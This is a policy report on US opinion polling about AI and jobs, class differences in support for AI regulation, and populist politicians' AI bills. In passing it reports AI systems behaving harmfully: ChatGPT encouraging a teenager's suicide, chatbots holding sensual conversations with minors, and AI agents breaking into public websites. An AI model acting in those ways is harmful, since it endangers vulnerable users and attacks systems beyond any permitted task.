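More people express concern when a question covers their household as well as themselves. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported that 53% of adults were concerned that AI would put them or someone they live with out of work. Concern was spread "fairly evenly" across education levels. Reuters noted that Democrats, who include more graduates, were more worried than Republicans (61% to 47%), but this party gap doesn't mean that graduates were more worried than other people. The poll surveyed 4,531 adults from June 3 to 8. In the full results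 from Ipsos (2026), 27% were very concerned about their household and 41% were very concerned that AI would eliminate jobs in some professions.

One poll did find slightly more worry among the less educated. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), a survey of 2,585 registered voters in early June, reported that 36% were very concerned about AI replacing them at work, compared with roughly 40% of those with a high school education or less. The accompanying chart uses the phrase "AI Replacing Workers", so people may have been thinking of workers in general. That would explain why concern was so much higher than in the Quinnipiac poll.

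A growing minority of U.S. workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) put the share at 27%, up seven points from a year earlier. It was 15% in 2021 and 22% in 2023, when college-educated workers were almost as worried as others, according to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*. If those trends continue, more working-class voters will feel threatened, but so will more graduates.

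### What robots did to elections

Industrial robots provide a better test of the later steps than a poll can, because they displaced workers over many years and elections followed.

*Political Machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) compared local labor markets across the United States and found that Trump did significantly better in 2016 in areas more exposed to robots. It measured exposure by combining each area's mix of industries with the pace at which those industries adopted robots. The researchers estimated that if exposure had not increased in the years just before the election, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency. Trump carried each of those states by less than one percentage point, so even a small effect would have been enough. Because the study compares places, it can't establish that the people who changed their votes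 were the ones whose jobs were at risk.

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig looked at individuals in *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right* (2021), which covers 13 Western European countries from 1999 to 2015. They could not just use people's current jobs. A man who lost his place on an assembly line and now drives a delivery van would look safe from robots, although robots had already cost him his job. So they estimated which occupations a person with his characteristics would probably have had before robots spread. In simplified form:

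exposure = (Σ probability of each occupation × how easily robots can do it) × pace of robot adoption in the country

People more exposed to robots were more likely to support radical-right parties. This relationship remained after controlling for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and exposure to globalization. It was clearer in data on individuals than in regional averages, because robots help some people and hurt others in the same town.

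Together these studies are good evidence that automation can increase support for right-wing populists, but weak evidence that it creates support for limiting technology, because these politicians did not propose such limits. Trump's 2016 campaign attacked trade deals and immigration, and his senior advisers rejected the idea that automation had caused the decline of manufacturing.

### Whom workers blame

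In *Misattributed blame* (2022), the political scientist Nicole Wu argued that workers who face automation often blame foreigners. Wu matched 2,652 people's descriptions of their work, taken from a large academic survey, the 2016 American National Election Studies, with estimates of how easily computers could do it. Workers at higher risk were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want less immigration, even after Wu accounted for party, education and other common explanations. Their risk had no clear relationship with opposition to outsourcing. In *Automation, Globalization and the (Mis)perception of Risks* (2023), Buzzelli found a similar tendency to blame migrants among people who lose from automation in six advanced economies.

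Correlations like these don't show whether people blame immigrants because they haven't been told about automation's threat to jobs. Baobao Zhang, also a political scientist, tested this in three experiments that told people about that threat. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019), the information neither reduced opposition to globalization nor increased support for policies to prepare workers. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reported that people kept their views on trade and immigration even when they read that automation was the bigger danger to jobs.

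Those experiments predate ChatGPT, but Zhang got a similar result more recently with Anil Menon. They gave people forecasts of when "transformative AI" would arrive, ranging from 2026 to 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs but did not meaningfully change their support for government responses such as retraining.

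These results don't contradict the robot studies, because reading a forecast is a much milder experience than losing a job. Retraining and trade barriers are also different from restrictions on AI, and someone who sees no point in a retraining course could still want to stop his employer from automating his work. But the experiments do cast doubt on the idea that campaigners can win working-class voters just by telling them that AI will take their jobs.

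Workers may find it easier to blame AI than they did robots. When the 2016 survey asked people to name the country's most important problem, only three of 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% a year earlier. Wu thought automation made a poor political target partly because there was no obvious group of people to blame. AI companies, however, have famous and very rich leaders whom workers can blame, and some employers cite AI when they announce layoffs.

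However, blame alone may not bring people to the polls. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and concluded that politicizing AI reduces its potential to mobilize people. Armin Granulo and two colleagues found that seeing AI as a replacement for workers lowers political engagement, according to AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026). Perhaps people who believe that job losses are inevitable see little reason to vote about them. Granulo's team suggested telling people that democratic choices can still shape how AI affects work, and a populist campaign would be sensible to do the same.

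### The comparison with trade

Many people expect AI to repeat the politics of free trade, including union leaders who compare it with NAFTA, the North American trade agreement. In the parallel Niquette and Cook describe, economists and executives promised long-run benefits from trade, but millions of voters felt they had lost out, and the disruption helped bring Trump to power.

Research on trade suggests that job losses can move votes. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) found that American areas whose industries faced growing competition from Chinese imports moved toward Republicans in presidential elections. In congressional elections, exposed areas with a White majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while exposed areas where most people belonged to racial minorities became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. If job losses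 from AI have the same effect, they will help populists on both sides without bringing their voters together.

Trade also lowered prices, which makes it harder to campaign against, and AI may lower them too. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues (2025) tested how people weigh effects on prices against effects on jobs. They used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies the features of proposals to measure how much each feature affects people's choices. The 6,000 participants in the United States and Canada evaluated proposals that involved moving jobs abroad or using generative AI, with varying effects on employment and prices. Changes in prices mattered to them at least as much as changes in employment. For voters who already worry about the cost of living, cheaper goods could offset a good deal of concern about other people's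 jobs.

Participants also preferred AI to offshoring, Democrats most strongly. By 2026, US polls found Democrats more worried about AI than Republicans, so it is unclear whether they would still prefer it so strongly, though they might if they dislike offshoring even more. A later study by the same team found that beliefs about AI's economic effects tend to follow party lines. Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that politicians could easily exploit these divisions.

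### If office workers lose their jobs first

A wave of office job losses would be less visible than the factory closures of the 2000s, which whole towns noticed. If an employer uses AI to avoid hiring ten junior analysts, the people who would have got those jobs don't know they missed out. They are probably also spread across several cities, which makes them less likely to form a local voting bloc.

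They would also be more Democratic and more likely to vote than displaced factory workers were. Anger among young graduates could help left-wing populists more than Trump's movement. It would also strengthen support for AI regulation, but the added support would not come from the working class.

Many office workers also have reason to accept AI because they find it useful. In Western Europe, workers who are highly exposed to AI tend to expect better pay and job prospects, so *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that exposure is more likely to weaken support for redistribution. However, in a British experiment with 1,041 working-age adults, those who were given generative AI to use became more supportive of progressive social policy, even though they felt no more at risk and viewed the technology more favorably (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, *Rage Against the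 Machine?*, 2024). Using AI might therefore make workers want a stronger safety net but leave them unwilling to restrict the tools they use.

Among working-class people, the first two steps of the argument are most likely to hold for clerks, receptionists and call-center agents without degrees. Most of them are women, and in the Quinnipiac poll 39% of employed women were concerned that AI may make their jobs obsolete, compared with 23% of employed men. That gap is larger than any the poll found by education or type of work. Women in office jobs who have no degree are more likely to revolt over AI job losses than the factory workers and tradesmen politicians usually have in mind, but none of these surveys gives separate results for them.

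## Which AI rules do working-class voters want?

Most working-class Americans want the government to regulate AI more than it does, and so do most other Americans. When pollsters describe a particular rule for AI developers, people without degrees are usually less supportive than graduates, partly because more of them are undecided. A temporary ban on more powerful AI is an exception. People without degrees are about twice as likely as graduates to choose it over safety rules, though only a quarter of people without degrees do.

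### Support for rules, by education

Three pollsters asked about AI rules in 2026 and published the results by education. Quinnipiac University's March telephone poll asked adults whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI. YouGov's *Industry Regulation* (2026) reports a March web survey that asked adult citizens how much regulation various industries should have, and 683 of them answered about AI. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, has the most detailed questions. The institute favors AI regulation, but many of its questions give arguments from both sides.

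| Subject | Poll | Answer | No degree | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More regulation | Quinnipiac University | The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 71% | 80% |
| More regulation | YouGov | AI should be "much more regulated" | 57% | 64% |
| Developer testing | AI Policy Institute | Support a bill requiring safety tests before release | 66% | 80% |
| Slower development | AI Policy Institute | Ban more powerful AI for now, rather than have no regulation | 63% | 63% |
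| Slower development | AI Policy Institute | Ban more powerful AI for now, rather than require guardrails | 25% | 13% |
| Local data centers | Quinnipiac University | Oppose an AI data center in my community | 64% | 67% |
| Local data centers | AI Policy Institute | Allow no new ones here, rather than allow them without AI rules | 56% | 58% |
| Local data centers | AI Policy Institute | Allow no new ones here, rather than allow them with AI guardrails | 40% | 35% |

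In the two online surveys, a gap of less than nine or ten points could easily be due to chance. That leaves three differences in the table that are probably real: graduates are more likely to think the government does too little and to support required testing, and non-graduates are more likely to prefer a ban to guardrails.

Support for regulation is somewhat higher among graduates than non-graduates, but it does not rise with income. In the Quinnipiac University poll, between 74% and 77% of people in every income bracket said the government was not doing enough. In the YouGov survey, 63% of people with family incomes below $50,000 wanted AI "much more regulated", compared with 54% of those with $100,000 or more. When those who wanted it "somewhat more regulated" are included, the total is 78% in both groups.

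Support for the testing bill was 14 points lower among non-graduates than graduates, partly because more of them were unsure (19%, compared with 11% of graduates). They were also more likely to oppose it (15%, compared with 9%). Among people who took a side, 81% of non-graduates and 90% of graduates were in favor. Party does not explain the difference, because 72% of both Democrats and Republicans supported the bill. Support varied much more by age than by education, with 83% of voters aged 65 and over in favor but only 46% of those under 35.

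### What happens to support for a ban when there is an alternative

The AI Policy Institute came closest to asking about slower development with two questions on a ban. The proposed ban would make it illegal to build AI systems more powerful than today's until research had proved them safe. When the only other choice was no regulation, 63% of graduates and the same share of non-graduates picked the ban. The institute then offered the ban alongside "regulatory guardrails", meaning mandatory safety measures and security standards for the most advanced models. Support for the ban fell by 38 points among non-graduates and by 50 points among graduates.

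Most people who choose a ban over nothing want some kind of protection and will accept a milder one. A campaigner who quotes the 63% as support for halting AI is counting many people who would prefer guardrails. The quarter of non-graduates who still wanted a ban is larger than opinion about testing would suggest. Some of them may think that rules with exceptions and inspections won't work, and others may find a ban easier to picture than a guardrail.

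Non-graduates are less opposed to new data centers in their community when the alternative to a ban includes guardrails. Fifty-six percent wanted no new ones if the alternative was to allow them with no AI rules. When the alternative included guardrails, such as safety requirements and job protections, 40% wanted no new ones and 43% accepted them. Graduates were more willing to accept data centers with guardrails, with 54% accepting and 35% refusing.

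The guardrails in that question did not cover the most common complaints about data centers. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 72% of people who opposed one nearby cited electricity costs as a reason, 64% cited water use and 41% cited noise. Developers could address some of those objections by paying for their own power, but a rule on testing AI models would not address any of them. Supporters most often cited job creation (77%). Opposition was 66% to 69% in every income bracket up to $200,000, and people above that were again the exception, at 56%.

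### How many of a policy's supporters lack a degree

After weighting, 63% of the likely voters in the AI Policy Institute survey had no four-year degree and 37% had one. That makes it possible to work out who supports the testing bill:

- supporters without a degree: 0.63 × 0.66 = 41.6% of all likely voters
- supporters with a degree: 0.37 × 0.80 = 29.6% of all likely voters
- share of supporters without a degree: 41.6 / (41.6 + 29.6) = 58%

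The two groups of supporters add up to 71% of likely voters, which matches the survey's overall result. Non-graduates make up 58% of the bill's supporters, compared with 63% of the sample.

By the same calculation, non-graduates who prefer a ban to guardrails are 15.8% of likely voters (0.63 × 0.25), and graduates who prefer a ban are 4.8% (0.37 × 0.13). Non-graduates therefore make up 77% of those who prefer a ban. This group is much more working-class than the testing bill's supporters, but at 21% of likely voters it is less than a third the size.

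These results depend on how many non-graduates vote. If they made up 57% of voters, as in the 2024 exit poll, they would be 52% of the testing bill's supporters and 72% of those who prefer a ban. If turnout among non-graduates were a little lower, most of the testing bill's supporters would be graduates.

### A choice between safety and innovation

Poll questions often let people support a rule without giving anything up. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used a conjoint experiment to make people choose between goals. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country.

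Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set, a short text described benefits and risks. The proposals varied at random in three ways: whether they aimed to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. People picked one proposal from each pair and rated both on a seven-point scale.

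A feature's effect is how much more or less often people chose proposals with it than proposals without it. Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" people, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 "non-elite" people, who had none of these. The comparison leaves out people who had only one or two of the three.

| Feature | Effect, all countries | Effect, United States | Elite effect minus non-elite effect |
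|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, rather than innovation | +12.5 points | +16.8 points | −8.5 points |
| Government, rather than technology firms | +2.9 points | +2.8 points | +8.6 points |
| International, rather than national | +2.9 points | +0.4 points (not significant) | +1.5 points (not significant) |

In the United States, the aim of a proposal mattered about six times as much as who would write the rules. Lundgren and Tallberg estimate that, for national rules, Americans would choose a safety proposal run by technology firms about 57% of the time and an innovation proposal run by the government about 43% of the time. Although 44% of the American respondents failed a test of whether they had read a question to the end, results across the seven countries were similar and slightly stronger among people who passed.

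Before the experiment, participants also rated their agreement that AI requires regulation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The American average was 5.4. Across all countries, people with high incomes scored 0.62 points higher than those with low incomes, and people with high education scored 0.66 points higher than those with low education, after Lundgren and Tallberg accounted for age, country, views of AI and other factors. Occupation made no clear difference. Professionals scored 0.08 points below people with no job and manual workers 0.09 points below, and both differences could be due to chance.

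The education result is weaker evidence about American non-graduates than it appears. "Low" education means not finishing upper secondary school, which was true of only 7% of the American sample. The middle group runs from high school graduates to people with two-year degrees, so it contains most of the people American pollsters call non-college. This group differs from the highly educated by only 0.16 points. The income result may not apply to the United States either, since income made little difference to support for more regulation in the American polls.

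### Why the well-off can want more regulation but less safety

The people most convinced that AI needs regulation are also less inclined to put safety first. These findings don't conflict, because they come from questions about different things. The agreement question covers regulation of any kind, including rules that help companies by setting common standards. In the experiment, both proposals regulate AI, and people can only say which they prefer.

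A question about regulation in general can make well-off voters look like firmer supporters of restrictive AI policy than they are. Suppose a lawyer strongly agrees that AI needs regulation and scores it 7, while a cleaner who has thought less about the subject scores it 5. The lawyer thinks some rules should protect people and others should encourage new products, so she chooses the safety proposal only slightly more than half the time. The cleaner nearly always chooses safety when he has to say what the rules are for, so restrictive AI policy is closer to what he wants.

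Another problem with the safety result is that the elite and non-elite groups come from different mixes of countries. India and China supplied almost half of the high-income participants, and people there only slightly preferred safety (by 3 points in India and 1 in China). Even if rich and poor people in each country had identical preferences, averaging the national results by where each income group lives would give the rich a safety preference of about 9 points and the poor one of about 15. Differences between countries could therefore account for much of the 8.5-point gap, though perhaps less than this calculation suggests, because it uses unweighted income figures and the survey's weights reduce the influence of well-educated Indians.

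The same calculation for government authority gives a gap of less than one point, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg found a gap of 8.6 points. Their finding that elites are keener on government control is therefore more secure than their finding that elites care less about safety. But the finding on government control was not part of their original plan for the study, and they did not publish a breakdown by class for the United States.

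American polling supports the result on government. When the AI Policy Institute asked who should lead on safety standards, 68% of graduates and 58% of non-graduates chose the government, while 21% and 26% chose the companies. But American graduates showed no sign of caring less about safety. Asked whether the government should focus on helping AI companies move fast or on reviewing models for serious risks, 75% of graduates and 65% of non-graduates chose safety review. That question ties safety to the federal government, so neither answer suits someone who wants safety but distrusts Washington.

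### Retraining, new jobs and who should pay

When working-class voters ask the government to act on AI, they may not have rules for developers in mind. Working Families Power, a progressive organizing and research group allied with the Working Families Party, commissioned a poll about jobs from Justice Research Group in June 2026. The pollster contacted 2,511 working-class registered voters, including extra interviews in swing districts. The New Republic reported that the poll defined class by a combination of family income, education, type of work, home ownership and whether people had anything to fall back on if they lost their job.

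Seventy-three percent of these voters were concerned that AI would lead to job losses in the United States, and 62% were concerned about their own work or income or that of people close to them. At least 80% wanted the government to support retraining for people who lose work to AI. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reports that 84% supported free training or education for all displaced workers, and 79% wanted companies to share productivity gains through higher pay, better benefits or shorter hours. The least popular of the measures for workers had 69% support. It would tax large companies that replace people with AI and use the money for an unemployment fund.

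Support for a pause on data center construction to study its effects was lower, at 60%. In a separate poll reported in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), 49% supported a moratorium on new data centers, 16% opposed one, 27% neither supported nor opposed one, and 8% did not know. Three quarters of those who took a side were in favor. The different answer options could easily account for the gap between 60% and 49%, so these figures are no evidence that working-class voters support a pause more than other people do.

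The Working Families Power poll has no other voters for comparison, so it can't show that working-class voters are keener on its remaining proposals either. Some of its wording also invites agreement. Seventy-three percent endorsed the statement that "AI should work for working people, not just make billionaires richer", followed by a clause about everyone else worrying about their job, but probably few people would say the opposite. Polling for the AFL-CIO, the main federation of US unions, found even higher support, at over 90%, for job and privacy protections (*New Polling*).

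Working Families Power previously compared classes' views on general economic policy in a survey of more than 5,000 registered voters. Sixty-nine percent of working-class voters supported a national jobs guarantee, and Common Dreams reported that middle- and upper-class voters were far less likely to support one. If support for AI job policies follows the same pattern, those policies would suit a class-based movement better than developer testing, which graduates support more than non-graduates do.

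Blue Rose Research asked 6,594 people on March 11, 2026 what the government should do first for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Fifty-four percent wanted it to make sure there were good new jobs for them, 17% wanted it to give people money directly, and 15% thought it should not intervene. New jobs were the most popular answer among both Kamala Harris's 2024 voters (57%) and Trump's (51%), so most non-graduates probably prefer them too, though Blue Rose did not give these results by education. The Working Families Party's program also offers displaced workers union jobs rather than a cash dividend, according to Mother Jones' *The Working Families Party Is Riding The Anti-AI Wave* (2026).

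Blue Rose also asked who should pay for a program to protect workers. Forty-nine percent preferred a tax on the companies that profit most from AI, and 27% preferred a tax on the net worth of people with more than $50 million. Trump voters were about as likely as Harris voters to choose the company tax (50% and 47%), but less likely to choose the wealth tax (20% and 33%). A politician who wants support from both sides would therefore do better to tax AI companies than the rich in general. However, the question didn't offer "no tax" as an option, and a quarter of people were unsure.

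Trump voters were less enthusiastic when asked about limiting profits. Fifty-five percent of all respondents thought tech companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should be financially responsible for the jobs it eliminates. Sixty-four percent of Harris voters and 46% of Trump voters held this view, though only 30% of Trump voters chose the alternative, that companies should profit as much as the market allows.

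These answers don't measure how much people care. In the same slides, Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, although it had grown in importance more than any other issue over the previous year.

### Do people who distrust government want it to regulate AI?

Politicians who promise to protect workers from AI usually mean that the government will do it, but many working-class voters distrust the government. Jacobin (2025), which defines the working class as people without a degree in the bottom two thirds of incomes, found that middle- and upper-class Americans now hold more egalitarian views than the working class on some economic issues, often those involving regulation, government spending or taxes on the rich. This argument implies that working-class anger at AI companies will not turn into support for new federal powers.

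This doesn't seem to make non-graduates reject regulation outright. In the YouGov survey, they were about as likely as graduates to want much more regulation of drug companies (37%, compared with 36% of graduates) and of oil and gas (35%, compared with 30%). Far more non-graduates, 57%, wanted much more regulation of AI. When Quinnipiac University asked about AI-generated images and audio in political ads, only 13% of non-graduates and 7% of graduates said the federal government should leave them unregulated.

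Internationally, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who trust their government were no more likely than people who distrust it to think that AI requires regulation. But people with more confidence in their government had a stronger preference for government, rather than technology firms, to write the rules.

The AI Policy Institute survey suggests something similar for the United States. The table lists seven of its proposals, ordered by the gap between graduates and non-graduates.

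| Proposal | No degree | Degree | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI | 85% | 87% | 2 points |
| No AI smarter than humans until companies show that they can control it | 81% | 85% | 4 points |
| A formal safety review before release | 63% | 68% | 5 points |
| Government safety testing | 56% | 65% | 9 points |
| Safety standards led by government, not companies | 58% | 68% | 10 points |
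| A permanent legal basis for the federal AI testing office | 58% | 73% | 15 points |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | 49% | 64% | 15 points |

Graduates and non-graduates agree about simple limits on what companies may build. They differ most over giving work to a federal office and cooperating with foreign governments, and non-graduates were more likely to oppose these proposals or be unsure about them. Twenty-one percent of non-graduates opposed putting the federal testing office on a permanent basis, compared with 10% of graduates, and 30% opposed shared international standards, compared with 19% of graduates.

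Besides distrust of government, the wording of the proposals may explain this pattern. The first two are short statements presented without a counterargument, which people tend to agree with. The proposals with the widest gaps came with long descriptions, which may put off people who follow politics less closely. Support for a bill to protect employees of AI companies who report safety risks fits this explanation better than distrust. The bill mainly restrains companies, yet 78% of graduates supported it and only 64% of non-graduates did. Its description mentioned two senators and non-disclosure agreements.

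Whichever explanation is right, a candidate who wants non-graduates to support rules for AI developers would probably do better to describe the limit than the agency that will enforce it. Preemption would be hard to sell to them. Only 16% of non-graduates thought states should not be allowed to regulate AI, the same share as among graduates. Another 47% of non-graduates would let states regulate it until Congress passes a law, and 21% would let states set their own rules.

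## What do populist politicians say about AI, and what do they propose?

Populists in both parties tell voters that a few very rich men are building AI for their own benefit while it harms ordinary people. Those on the right talk mostly about children, electricity bills, jobs and faith, and most of their proposed laws would make companies report harm, pay for it or face lawsuits over it. Left-wing populists talk mostly about who owns and controls the technology. They want to stop data center construction, take half the stock of the largest AI companies and ban the most advanced systems.

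None of their federal bills seems to have become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January 2027 will lapse, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Josh Hawley, from transhumanism to the power bill

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri who may run for president in 2028, criticized transhumanism and AI in September 2025 at the National Conservatism Conference, a meeting of nationalist conservatives. Transhumanists believe that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Hawley argued that this ideal denies the worth of the "common man", on which he thinks the American republic rests. He added that AI threatens the common man's liberty by giving even more power to the people who already have the most.

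Senator Josh Hawley's staff published highlights under the title *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2025). But his evidence of job losses was a chief executive's forecast about entry-level white-collar jobs, and those losses would threaten young graduates more than manual workers such as welders. The forecast matches the warning Amodei had given that May.

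Hawley put children first in his proposals for regulation. He wanted enforceable technical standards to prevent harmful conversations between chatbots and minors, and serious thought about age checks. He cited internal Meta documents that permitted "sensual" conversations with children, and a teenager whom ChatGPT had encouraged to kill himself. Such rules would protect families of every class, but they would not stop employers from replacing staff with AI. Hawley ended by arguing that no class of men may rule over the rest because there is only one God.

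Hawley's later appeals focus more on everyday concerns. In an interview for Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy*, he named electricity rates and chatbots' harm to children as two populist issues that Republicans should rally around. He now blamed "some Silicon Valley company" for driving up utility prices for people who already find their bills too high, a complaint that voters can share without having an opinion on transhumanism or even AI. He said his views on regulation had become firmer because of conversations with parents whose children had come to harm after using chatbots. He still brought up religion, but to complain about chatbots that challenge users' beliefs.

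Hawley has written several bills with Democrats. The table lists five.

| Subject | Democratic partner | What the bill would do | Introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk evaluation | Richard Blumenthal | Have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for serious risks | September 2025 |
| Chatbots for minors | Richard Blumenthal | Make companies check ages and keep minors away from companion chatbots | October 2025 |
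| Layoff reporting | Mark Warner | Make companies report job cuts that AI causes to the Labor Department | November 2025 |
| Data center power costs | Richard Blumenthal | Make data centers supply their own power and disclose their utility use | February 2026 |
| Hacking by AI agents | Chris Murphy | Make developers and operators liable under civil and criminal law | October 2026 |

The risk evaluation bill covers an unusually wide range of dangers. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that the department would look for "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control over a system, a foreign adversary's use of it as a weapon, and serious damage to "healthy labor markets". The same program would therefore address a concern of most workers and a concern of AI safety advocates. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into public websites, Hawley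 and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote. House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act on AI before the elections, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

The layoff bill would require companies to report how many people they replaced with AI. It would not save any jobs directly, but it could affect whom workers blame for job losses, because they would know which companies replaced workers and how many. Blame is one of the weaker links between job losses and votes.

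Hawley's newest bill treats an AI agent as a product. It would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would apply the existing criminal penalties for hacking to both. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported its introduction on October 1, with Murphy as co-sponsor. The day before, Hawley told a Senate hearing that if an agent crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank, the people who made it should be responsible. Most of the other Republicans on his subcommittee talked about competition with China instead.

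In November, just after Republicans lost their Senate majority, Hawley went further and urged them to use their remaining weeks in control to pass several measures, including a national data center moratorium. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) found few senators who shared that exact position. Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, supports local moratoriums, and Blumenthal has not called for a national one. Matt Hasan, an economist the magazine interviewed, distinguished between politicians who want data centers to cover their own costs and politicians who would stop construction across the country. Hawley was in the first group for most of 2026.

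### Steve Bannon and Ron DeSantis

Steve Bannon, a former Trump White House adviser who hosts the *War Room* podcast, calls technology billionaires "broligarchs". He compared their appearance at Trump's 2025 inauguration to a surrender aboard the battleship *Missouri*, but said they never surrendered, according to Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat*. For more than a year he warned mainly about lost jobs. By September 2026 he was also talking about catastrophe, and he accused AI executives of wanting the public to bear the risk, including paying for bailouts, while they kept the profits.

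In May 2026, he and more than 60 other Trump allies signed a letter asking the president to require testing and government approval of the most powerful AI models before their release, although their movement usually wants less federal government. The signers compared AI to nuclear systems and aviation and objected to "unelected elites" who experiment on the public, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026).

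Trump gave them little of what they asked for. Four days after the letter became public, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Trump had dropped a planned order to set up government testing. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had lobbied against it. On June 2, Trump signed an order that lets companies volunteer their models for review. It expressly creates no licensing, permitting or approval requirement, according to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*.

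Bannon nevertheless prefers to work through the president. He told an audience in September that legislation would be "enormously complicated" and slow (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*). An executive order is quicker but requires Trump's agreement, and Trump had called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax the day before Bannon spoke.

Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, has pursued AI regulation at the state level. In late 2025 he attacked federal preemption of state AI laws as a favor to Big Tech. He proposed state rules to protect children who use chatbots, keep the costs of data centers off household utility bills and let local governments refuse data centers. Florida's data center regulations took effect on July 1, 2026 (Turner, 2026, *Trump airport, data center regulations among new laws*). DeSantis blames the same companies as Hawley but stresses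 harms that a state can address. These subjects are also legally safer, because Trump's preemption plan would spare state rules on child safety and data centers.

### Bernie Sanders, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Greg Casar

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont who caucuses with Democrats, has consistently blamed "AI oligarchs", including Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. During 2026 his emphasis shifted from jobs and wealth to the danger that nobody will be able to control AI, and his proposals grew more drastic.

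He began with data centers. With Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, he proposed a national moratorium that would last until Congress passes laws that meet a list of conditions. Gizmodo described them:

- The government must review and approve AI systems before release.
- Data centers must not raise electricity prices or worsen climate change.
- Policies must be in place to prevent job displacement.
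- The public must share in the economic gains from AI.

Only the second condition is about data centers. The bill would halt construction to force Congress to pass a much broader AI law, so even a company that built its own power plant and silenced its fans would have to wait. Raphael Warnock, a Democratic senator from Georgia, wants a moratorium in his state but would lift it for any project that does not raise water or power bills, does not pollute, and involves no secrecy agreements or sweetheart deals. A resident whose only complaint is her electricity bill would get what she wants much sooner under Warnock's version.

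In June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the stock of the largest AI companies. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote those shares and could block decisions that hurt the public. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, puts the first annual dividend at more than $1,000 per person. If the fund is worth $7 trillion, a 5% payout would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of some 340 million Americans.

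The fund fits awkwardly with Sanders's later proposals. The commissioners could use their votes to slow AI down, which he says is one purpose of the bill. But the dividend would grow with the companies' value, so every household would have a financial reason to oppose a slowdown, and $1,000 is a substantial sum for a low-income family.

By August he wanted to stop the technology itself, and called on AI executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". In early September he announced a bill, which made him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His partner was Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They unveiled the text on September 23. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has three main parts:

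- A permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence.
- A temporary pause on advanced AI development until a new cabinet department has written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment.
- Penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

"Superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability, but the bill sets a lower threshold. According to the official summary from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the term would cover any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that a developer could easily modify to do so. It would also cover systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A strict regulator could argue that the first test already covers some existing models,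 while a lenient one could use "broad range" to exempt nearly all of them.

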